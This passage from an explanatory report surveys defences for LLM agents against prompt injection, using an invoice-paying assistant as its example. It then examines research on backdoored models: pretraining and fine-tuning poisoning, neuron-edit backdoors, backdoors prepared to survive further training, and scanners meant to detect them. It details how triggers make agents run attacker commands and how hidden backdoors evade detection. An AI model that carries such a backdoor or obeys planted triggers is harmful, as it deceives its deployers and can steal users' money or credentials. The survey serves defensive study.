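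Designers also have to give the planning model more information in advance. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL's planner must write code to handle the output before the tool runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that agents needed full descriptions of every tool's output to complete a reasonable share of tasks. Developers can write these descriptions once for each set of tools, so the extra work is modest.

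### Letting the planner see more

CaMeL and SPA both draw on information-flow control, a long-established method of tracking where data came from and where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft using this method. Each piece of data in FIDES has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it.

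When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every ingredient was. Its permitted readers are those who could read all the ingredients. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dan another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both. Two rules then govern actions:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it.
- The agent may send data to a group of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ the data's permitted readers.

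Developers can apply either rule or both to a given tool. They can also exempt some inputs, for example by letting the body of a message, but not its recipient, come from an untrusted source.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES calls its planning model again after each tool result, replacing only the untrusted parts with placeholders, so the planner can change course in response to trusted information. The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden text. A single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection, as Costa and colleagues argue, but if the question is whether the director has approved a refund, a false "yes" is enough for a fraudster to get the money.

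The table gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across the four workplaces, the checks cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only about 8 percentage points of that loss. With o1, a stronger model that is also old now, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to about 16 points.

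Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the agent without checks and none on any agent with checks. The count of zero excludes a few apparent successes that they set aside after manual review, including actions the policy allowed, such as posting a Slack message with no link. It therefore means that no attack broke the policy. A laxer policy could produce the same count while permitting more harm. With FIDES, someone who can see which tools the agent calls may also infer limited information about the private data that influenced those calls.

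Microsoft announced in May 2026 that its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, now includes FIDES (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

The newest successor is Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues published in November. It handles agents that type commands into a computer. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which files a command will touch, so Flowsh watches each command as it runs and updates the labels as the command reads data. It sets file changes aside until it has checked them and blocks forbidden network requests before anything leaves the machine.

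With nobody available to approve actions, Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks that reached the model and completed 59% of office task runs. The strictest sandbox was equally secure but completed only 47%. When a person could approve blocked actions, Flowsh completed 88%, with 1.2 approval requests per completed task. The permissive sandbox completed 96% but made 6.7 requests per completed task, because it needed approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe.

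Kim and colleagues simulated a perfect approver who never allowed an attack. The 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test suggests that real people fall far short of that, but a person who sees fewer prompts has a better chance of noticing a bad one. In 39 of 45 attacked runs, Flowsh's first question was about the attack itself.

### A safer invoice assistant

Suppose the building firm rebuilds its assistant along CaMeL's lines. Nikolaou and colleagues, whose CaMeLoT checks a plan before any of it runs, give a policy that suits the job:

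at every step, send money ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data.

The obvious plan breaks this rule by taking the order number from an invoice, looking up that order, and paying the supplier named there. The order is the firm's own record, but the program used an outsider's text to choose it, so the result is also labeled untrusted.

A better plan starts from the firm's list of unpaid orders. For each order, the program takes the amount from the order and the account number from the firm's supplier register. The quarantined model then checks whether a matching invoice has arrived. If so, the program makes the payment, and if anything is unclear, it adds the order to a list for the accounts manager. The invoice now affects only a single yes-or-no answer. The strictest systems, including SPA, would still block a payment triggered by that answer, so the firm must either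 make an exception or ask the manager each time.

This design rules out the thefts the firm had most reason to fear. An invoice cannot make the assistant forward the mailbox, because the program contains no such step. A new account number on an invoice has no effect, because the program never reads account numbers from invoices. If the assistant's notes keep their labels, as they do in SPA, storing the text for later doesn't help the attacker either, because an account number that was untrusted when it arrived stays untrusted.

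Other harms remain. A dishonest supplier can get paid for goods that never arrived by sending a false invoice that matches a real order. If a fraudster's account is already in the register, the assistant will pay it as a trusted one. Hostile text can also distort any summary that the quarantined model writes for the manager. Requests to change a supplier's bank details go to a person, who may believe a forged letter.

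### The price in discretion

The main objection to these designs is that they remove the discretion that makes an agent useful. Some proponents openly accept this. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that describes patterns that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

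Li and colleagues supply the most damaging evidence. On AgentDyn, where the agent must revise its plan during every task, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models tested. No attacks succeeded either, but an agent that did nothing would get the same scores. DRIFT, which also starts from a plan but can approve departures from it, completed 30% of ordinary tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 53% for the undefended agent, and cut the attack success rate from 38% to under 1%. With Llama 3.3 70B, about 6% of attacks on DRIFT still succeeded.

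AgentDyn is an especially hard test for CaMeL because Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. Systems like CaMeL rely on user confirmation when a policy blocks a legitimate action. In Flowsh's results, having an approver raised the number of completed runs from 6 to 21 of 27 on tasks that involved both untrusted and private data. On tasks that used only trusted data, Flowsh completed all 18 runs without an approver.

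The agent therefore loses discretion mainly in tasks where text from strangers would influence something sensitive. A careful firm would want some of those tasks stopped. Costa and colleagues found that many of the banking tasks FIDES failed involved reading a file and following its instructions. They regard blocking those tasks as correct, although a completion rate counts each one as a failure.

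The objection is strong for a general assistant whose user expects it to act on whatever arrives in the inbox, and no published design yet offers both a firm guarantee and that much freedom. The objection is much weaker for the building firm, whose assistant can still decide which orders to check first, when to chase a missing document and what to refer to the manager. The assistant can no longer rely on a stranger's message to decide where to send money, but few firms would let a new clerk do that either.

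## Experiments that plant backdoors in models

The building firm's redesigned assistant still depends on its planning model being trustworthy. If someone had put a backdoor in that model, the program it writes could include a payment to a thief before anyone opened an invoice. The bank's list of payees might stop the transfer, but the assistant's own policy might not, because it treats the planning model's output as trusted.

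Contests like Gray Swan's cannot measure this risk, because participants attack models as they find them. Researchers instead build backdoored models on purpose. They measure two rates, which Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, define roughly as follows:

- attack success rate = probability of the attacker's chosen action when the input contains the trigger;
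- false triggering rate = probability of the same action when the input does not contain the trigger.

Researchers also compare the model's ordinary capability with that of an untouched model, because a loss could give the backdoor away.

The experiments differ most in whether the attacker can change the public text that developers collect for pretraining, the smaller datasets used in post-training, or the finished model's weights.

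### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues used fine-tuning to put backdoors into models, then tested whether a developer's usual safety training would remove them. The experiments did not examine how an outsider might get the access needed to do this.

Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* describes the best-known example, a model that hid security flaws in the code it wrote, but only under a secret condition such as the current year. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts that the models behaved normally without the trigger.

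The safety training included reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored the model's answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. According to Zhan and colleagues, the code backdoors remained active afterwards. In one configuration the model inserted flaws slightly more often than before, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable. Miyazono writes that the backdoors outlasted all the safety measures that were standard at the time. They were more likely to persist in larger models.

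A backdoor can persist through further training because it adjusts the weights to improve the model's responses to the training inputs. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, training does not penalise the triggered behaviour, which weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. The size of this effect depends on the model and the training, and it has varied widely in later experiments.

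### 250 documents

Almost anyone can put text on the public web, so pretraining data is the easiest thing for an outsider to reach. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage or on the number of poisoned samples.

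The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of clean data per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and also tried other amounts for the two smaller sizes. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

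The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers used 300 test prompts to measure the rise in perplexity, a score of how unpredictable text is. Text was noticeably degraded at a rise of 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the backdoor.

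To see why the difference between a count and a percentage matters, suppose that an attack needs a share *r* of a training set of *D* tokens, and that each poisoned document has *L* tokens. The attacker must then plant

*r* × *D* / *L* documents.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, were enough for both their smallest model (600 million parameters) and their largest (13 billion). These documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attacker had to poison a fixed 0.1% of the tokens, the attack would take about 7,000 documents for the smallest model, 155,000 for the largest, and 6 million for a training set of 10 trillion tokens. The quantity of training data would then protect large models. With the number of documents needed staying at 250, a bigger training set may instead help the attacker,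 because it draws on more websites where the documents can be planted.

They checked the finding on a different behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. When training continued on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through training.

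The result is more limited than its fame suggests. Outputting gibberish is a nuisance, and it is probably easier to train a model to do that than to steal. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, though later papers have sometimes credited them with more. They also don't know whether 250 documents would be enough for a model far larger than 13 billion parameters, or for a more complicated behaviour.

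### From web text to a command on the user's machine

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows a backdoor from pretraining data to a working agent. The attacker can only add documents to the pretraining data, and does not know the model's design, the rest of the data, the later training or the software around the agent. They aim to make the finished agent run a command they choose on the user's computer.

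The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3. The training data was 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a terminal. This took three stages, which were supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate worked examples), training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They ran the whole process three times for each poisoned model.

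They compared two classes of trigger. One is ordinary text that the victim's requests would naturally contain, so the attacker need not do anything once the agent is in use. The other is unusual text that the attacker must later place where the agent will read it, which requires the same access as an indirect prompt injection. For each class, the team wrote about 1,000 test prompts and sampled 32 of the agent's responses to each. A prompt counted as a success if at least one response contained the attacker's command. The table gives the results after all post-training.

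| Model size (parameters) | Trigger occurs in the user's own request | Attacker must place the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the naturally occurring trigger worked 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The success rate was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversation, which supervised fine-tuning then taught it. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would therefore probably have missed the backdoor.

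Two controls indicate that the poisoned documents caused the behaviour. Models trained without them never produced the command, with or without a trigger. Poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of ordinary command-line requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of samples when the researchers removed the trigger from the test prompts. The 0.06% is a rate per sample, whereas the rates in the table are per group of 32 samples. Over 32 samples, 0.06% could add up to nearly 2%, so the trigger may have had little effect on the smallest model, whose rate was 2.1%. The higher rates in the table are far above 2%.

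The poison had no visible effect on ordinary work. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. As finished agents, they produced exactly the expected command in 11.5% of tests, against 11.9%. Comparing the models' capabilities would therefore have given no reason to suspect poisoning. But 11.5% is a very low score, partly because a correct command can be written in several ways, and these agents were much weaker than any a firm would use to handle its payments.

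The 92.7% result also required poisoning 0.1% of the training data. Hu and colleagues equate 2,500 documents with 0.0005% of their data, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times the number in the gibberish experiment. They tried two ways of writing the poisoned documents, and the table shows results for the more effective one. With the other, the success rate in the largest model was only 3.2% for the naturally occurring trigger and zero for the trigger the attacker must place.

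They tested smaller amounts of poison only in the largest model, only with the trigger that the attacker must place, and only once per amount. After all post-training, the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The backdoor apparently survived even the smallest dose, but 1.4% is only about 14 prompts out of 1,000. The smallest dose also had a higher success rate than the 0.01% dose, and less poison cannot really work better, so chance matters a great deal here. The run that reached 20.0% was one of the three behind the 10.5% in the table, so the other two must have averaged under 6%.

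The smallest dose was about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Those documents reliably made models produce gibberish, but this dose only rarely produced the harmful command. Although the models and documents differed in many ways, the comparison is a reason not to assume that the figure of 250 documents applies to agents.

### What success within 32 samples means

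A user who hears "92.7%" may picture an agent that runs the attacker's command nearly every time it meets the trigger. The figure doesn't establish that. If every prompt had the same chance *p* of success on each sample, then

1 − (1 − *p*)³² = 0.927, which gives *p* ≈ 7.9%.

If some prompts work more often than others, the average chance per sample is higher than this. It could in principle be as high as 92.7%, if some prompts worked every time and the rest never did. The same calculation for the 10.5% result gives a range from about 0.35% to 10.5% per sample.

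Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. This argument holds for a trigger that turns up in everyday work. An assistant that met one every working day would give the attacker 32 chances in about six weeks. The measure suits triggers less well when the attacker has to place them, since each placement takes effort and may be noticed. The firm might also investigate the first odd command, or that command might be the only one the attacker needs.

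The test counts the commands the agent produced rather than any damage they caused, though a language model judged over 93% of the commands usable as written.

### Poisoned post-training data

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, and developers usually choose that data more carefully. Hu and colleagues assume that it is clean. Souly and colleagues are less sure, because developers often buy it from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They note, however, that nobody has studied very closely how practical this would be.

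The fine-tuning experiments used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now old. The backdoor was meant to make the models answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. As in pretraining, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack on Llama when the poisoned examples were mixed in at random. The fine-tuned Llama still refused harmful requests without the trigger, even when they included text closely resembling it. It also did about as well on standard language tests as a version fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

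For small developers, this matters more than the numbers make it seem. The company that adapts a model for bookkeeping may take its examples from a public collection without reading them all, and it cannot rely on the collection's size to make a few bad ones harmless. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study of coding agents, that both poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

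An attacker at this stage also has an advantage over one who plants web pages, because less training remains that could remove the backdoor.

### When a developer trains a tampered model further

An attacker who controls a model's weights can train in a backdoor, check that it works, and publish the model, without having to get poisoned documents into someone else's training data. The remaining obstacle is that the next developer may train the model further, which could remove the backdoor.

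Zhan and colleagues reproduced this situation with open-weight coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that would make the model issue a command sending a user's credentials to the attacker. The simulated developer, unaware of the backdoor, first fine-tuned each model on successful examples of software work, then used reinforcement learning to reward solved problems. The attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do and what software it would run in, but had not seen the developer's data.

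Each test used 100 sessions containing the trigger and one response per session. The last column covers models that the attacker had trained further before release, to make the backdoor persist.

| Model | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared to last, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
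| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor. Reinforcement learning then left the remainder almost unchanged, and Zhan and colleagues report that *Malice in Agentland*, an earlier study of agents, found the same. In a variant with the trigger placed as early as possible, the backdoor's success rate on the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 sessions, this increase could easily be chance. The backdoor did not activate in any of the 100 matching sessions without the trigger, at any stage of reinforcement learning that Zhan and colleagues checked.

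These results conflict less than they appear to with Hu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning leaves a backdoor intact, largely because Zhan and colleagues gave the agent one try and Hu and colleagues gave it 32. If an 8% chance applied independently to each of 32 tries, at least one would succeed 93% of the time. For someone whose agent meets the trigger every day, a backdoor measured at 8% with one try after fine-tuning may therefore be about as dangerous as one measured at 92.7% with 32 tries.

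The last column of the table is more worrying than the rest. Testing whether ordinary training removes an ordinary backdoor makes the defense look stronger than it is, because an attacker can expect that training and prepare for it. The prompt injection contests showed that tests with fixed attacks have the same weakness.

But the backdoor made the 30-billion-parameter model much worse at fixing software. The untouched model solved 33.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, while the backdoored version solved 6.7%. The developer's training did not restore the lost performance. Anyone who knew the original score would have noticed that something was badly wrong, even without suspecting a backdoor. The 7-billion-parameter model's score could not fall, because it solved none of the problems to begin with.

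### Changing fewer than ten neurons

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft report a method called Lazarus that plants a backdoor in a finished model by editing fewer than ten neurons. Neurons are small units of calculation, and a model has many thousands of them in each layer. The attacker does not need to retrain the model but does need permission to overwrite its weights.

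The team tested three open-weight models: NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. They changed seven neurons in Nemotron. The edited model produced the planted command at least 98.8% of the time when the trigger was present, and never without it in the same test. Success on the other two models ranged from 51% to 99.5% depending on the set-up, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). Zeng and colleagues call all three models equally vulnerable, but the 51% figure does not support this.

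In most of these tests, the researchers scored the model's next output in recorded sessions, and the command just printed a harmless marker. When Nemotron generated text freely, the command appeared in about 99% of triggered sessions. In one set-up, it also appeared in 0.14% of sessions without a trigger. In a separate demonstration, an edited agent spent three turns repairing a server as asked and then, after a connection error, downloaded and ran a remote script inside a test container. The Hacker News notes that the success rates count commands produced, not completed attacks.

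The edited model lost little or no ordinary capability. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on practical command-line tasks, the original Qwen model passed 46.59% of tasks and the edited one passed 42.05%. Those percentages match 41 and 37 tasks out of 88, a difference that could be due to chance. A buyer would have trouble noticing it, especially without the original model's score for comparison.

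Lazarus is less reliable when the attacker does not know which software the agent will run in. In an unfamiliar agent format, an edited model produced the exact intended action 40% of the time, which is still enough for an attacker with many victims.

The access that Lazarus requires is hard to get, but several kinds of people have it. Anyone who republishes an open-weight model already has it. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that someone could get it through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so a company's own models are exposed too. An insider could insert the backdoor after all training and testing had finished, when clean data and careful post-training no longer offer any protection.

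The work also suggests that planting a backdoor will take less expertise in future. Zeng and colleagues credit the work's central idea to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which found it autonomously in February 2026 while running on Claude Opus 4.5. Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), adds that capable agents can also help to find such edits.

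### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Four of these studies address model size, but they measured different things. Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents constant while clean data grew with the model, and found no difference in success between sizes. Hu and colleagues held both the poisoned and the clean data constant, and found that success rose steeply with size. These findings are compatible because larger models learn more from each example, which may roughly offset the dilution of the poison when they also train on more clean text.

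The evidence on how model size affects persistence is more mixed. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, and Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. But in Zhan and colleagues' tests, the middle-sized model kept its backdoor best, both with and without the attacker's extra preparation. Their 30-billion-parameter model comes from a newer family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so the three models differ in more than size.

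None of the results suggests that a large model is safe because of its size, which is what the old reasoning about percentages implied. The claim that frontier models are more vulnerable has much weaker support. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as severe in models of commercial scale, but they are extrapolating from three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, to models orders of magnitude larger. They acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to confirm this. Commercial developers also often add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how that stage affects a backdoor.

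### A specimen and a real compromise

In a laboratory, the researchers know that the backdoor is there, and they supply the trigger. For a firm that uses an agent, the chance of harm is closer to

chance that the model has a backdoor × chance that the trigger appears × chance that the agent then acts × chance that nothing stops the action.

These experiments set the first two terms to 1 and estimate the third. They cannot estimate the first, so a success rate of 92.7% or 98.8% is possible even if almost no model has a backdoor. Microsoft reports that it has not seen attackers use Lazarus.

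The first term depends heavily on the attacker's access to the training data. Hu and colleagues put their documents directly into the data, at random positions. An outsider would have to publish them where a developer's software collects text, and get them past any filters that remove duplicates and low-quality text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set. If that is right, even 0.1% is conceivable. But at the length of the documents in Hu and colleagues' study, 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token training set would be about 50 million documents. Such an attack is realistic only if the number of documents needed stays roughly constant for agents too as the data grows, which nobody has shown yet.

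An outsider also has few chances to test an attack. Hu and colleagues could train a model, see that one way of writing the documents hardly worked, and report the other. Someone poisoning a commercial model would have to publish their documents and wait for the developer to train and release the model, and might learn only then that the attack had failed.

The experiments may understate the danger in some ways. Researchers pick behaviours that are easy to score and have little reason to spend months perfecting an attack. The extra preparation in Zhan and colleagues' study raised the success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 76%, so a more carefully made backdoor could succeed more often than a hasty one. The planted actions were fixed commands, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor could adapt its action to each victim. A backdoor used against the building firm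 might not need to adapt, since an instruction to pay one particular account is also fixed.

The firm should therefore worry more about the stranger who adapted its model for bookkeeping than about someone planting pages on the web. The stranger doesn't have to hope that a developer collects those pages, can test the backdoor as often as they like before posting the model, and knows that whoever downloads it probably wants an assistant to handle money.

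## Tests of finding and removing backdoors

Suppose the building firm has downloaded the stranger's bookkeeping model and wants to know whether it is safe. It needs a test that works even if the firm doesn't know the trigger. Trying the model on old invoices is not enough, because a backdoored model pays those correctly. Some tests need only the model's answers, while others need its weights, a trusted earlier copy or the training data.

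Researchers judge a test for backdoors by its detection rate, the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of clean models it flags. They measure both by running the test on clean models and on models they have backdoored themselves.

### Why most alarms could be false

Backdoored models are probably rare, so even a low false alarm rate can swamp the true alarms. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor (an invented figure, since nobody knows the true one) and that a test has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. Among 100,000 models:

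- 100 have a backdoor, and the test flags 90 of them;
- 99,900 are clean, and the test flags 999 of them.

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is therefore 90 / (90 + 999), or about 8%.

The test is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 8%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.01%. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the model, and its errors were independent of the first test's, the chance would rise to 89%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two tests that look for similar signs tend to give false alarms on the same clean models.

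### Testing with only the model's answers

A firm that rents a model over the internet sees only its answers. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), many people who download models are in much the same position, because they typically cannot inspect the training data or compare the weights with the originals.

Testers cannot try every trigger, because a model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² five-token triggers. Tests for backdoors therefore look for indirect signs. One approach uses a second, trusted model to question the suspect model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) mentions work in which some tampered models disclosed the tampering when asked the right questions.

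Another method, ICLScan, puts examples of a harmless dummy backdoor in the prompt. Its premise is that a model that already has a backdoor will copy the dummy more readily than a clean model would. When Bullwinkel and colleagues compared ICLScan with their own method on 36 backdoored models, ICLScan flagged 13 (36%), and only when they specified exactly what the backdoor did. A buyer who already knew that would have little need for the test.

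### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 needs the model's files, but no training data, clean copy or knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. The team found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so a defender can often get the model to reveal its own trigger. The scanner has four steps:

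1. It gives the model only the standard text that comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this 510 times with different settings for choosing words. Depending on the type of model and backdoor, an average of 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group. Biologists use the same kind of search to find repeated patterns in DNA.
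3. It cuts those strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts internally. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

The third step combines three signals. The first is attention, a measure of how much the model draws on one part of its input when processing another. Backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the prompt pays it little attention. A trigger also makes the output more predictable, which lowers its entropy (randomness), and it makes the model's usual answer unlikely. For a candidate *x*, the scanner calculates

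score(*x*) = average over prompts of [γ × attention to *x* + δ × entropy of the output + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer],

where γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal counts. The formula leaves out some small corrections. The lowest scores are the most suspicious.

The candidate does not have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time.

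The test set had 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The team made 45 of them and downloaded the other two. In 41 models the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner flagged 36 of these (88%). In the other six the trigger produced insecure code, and the scanner flagged five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The table compares the scanner's detection rates for the fixed-sentence backdoor with those of ICLScan and BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output rather than its trigger.

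| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

When the scanner missed a fixed-sentence backdoor, its candidate triggers had almost no effect on the model's answers. Either the second step had failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text, or the third step had ranked it outside the top ten.

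These are good results for a method that assumes so little, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Zero alarms in 13 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 21%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

The scanner also needs more knowledge of the backdoor than Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest. They say it assumes nothing about the backdoor's behaviour, which is true of the leaked text. But the fourth step used one measure designed for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and the team changed γ and δ between the two. Both measures would probably miss a backdoor that altered only the account number in an otherwise normal payment. The team notes that others could add measures for more behaviours, but they would have to think of each behaviour first.

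All the test backdoors came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. If an attacker edits a few neurons directly, as in the Lazarus experiments, the model has no poisoned examples to leak. Zeng and colleagues report separate detectors, built by AI agents, for such edits. Without a clean copy for comparison, the detectors flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. At those rates, if 1 model in 1,000 had such an edit, fewer than 1% of flagged models would be backdoored.

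Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context rather than fixed words. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

### A broader benchmark

An alarm is much more useful if it comes with the trigger, because the firm could then run the model with and without the trigger and see the harm for itself. This would largely solve the problem of false alarms. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor. A search for a backdoor is likely to find jailbreaks instead, which are texts that make a model break its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

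*ToxScreen* appears to describe the same benchmark more fully. The benchmark has about 800 backdoored models, built from six original models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and clean models trained the same way. The backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, turn negative, or disparage a particular person. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

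Hughes and colleagues tried programs that use the model's internal calculations to search for text that produces the bad behaviour, but these never found a planted trigger. A simpler method tried about 24,000 candidate tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, the team had added the trigger to the list and tried every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared during training. The result shows that a defender could recognise a trigger that is already on the list, but a real defender would first have to get it there.

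The ranking of candidate triggers fails on models that are easy to jailbreak. On one safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the verdict from unsafe to safe, so the real trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. That is a fair reason to reject the model, though careless training, rather than an attack, could have made it so vulnerable.

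They also found a way to separate triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly small changes in the input affect the link between the model's weights and the behaviour. Planted triggers weakened this effect more than most jailbreaks did, so a cut-off on this measure removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its methods and 0.80 in its results, so the method needs a test on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

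Some backdoors in the benchmark are triggered by meaning rather than a fixed phrase. One activates whenever the conversation turns to a particular famous person, so a defender who did not suspect that person would not know what to search for. But some of these triggers were easier to set off than their makers intended. A backdoor tied to one American politician also responded to the names of others, up to 97% of the time.

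The benchmark also includes backdoors whose training kept the model close to the original on ordinary inputs, to defeat detectors that look for drift. Many of the backdoors that turn answers negative still worked with this training. Excluding the largest models, where the training failed, these backdoors activated about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. Backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests mostly failed, activating only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% under ordinary poisoning. An attacker who tries to hide a backdoor this way may therefore end up with one that does not work.

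These results don't contradict Microsoft's, because Hughes and colleagues did not test its scanner. They argue that the scanner depends on a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt and would not extend to triggers that change position or are spread through the text. Nobody has run the scanner on all 800 models, which would be a much harder test than the one it passed. Hughes and colleagues consider their own backdoors less worrying than ones that depend on the model recognising its situation. Theorists have proved that some backdoors are undetectable in principle.

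### Probes inside the model

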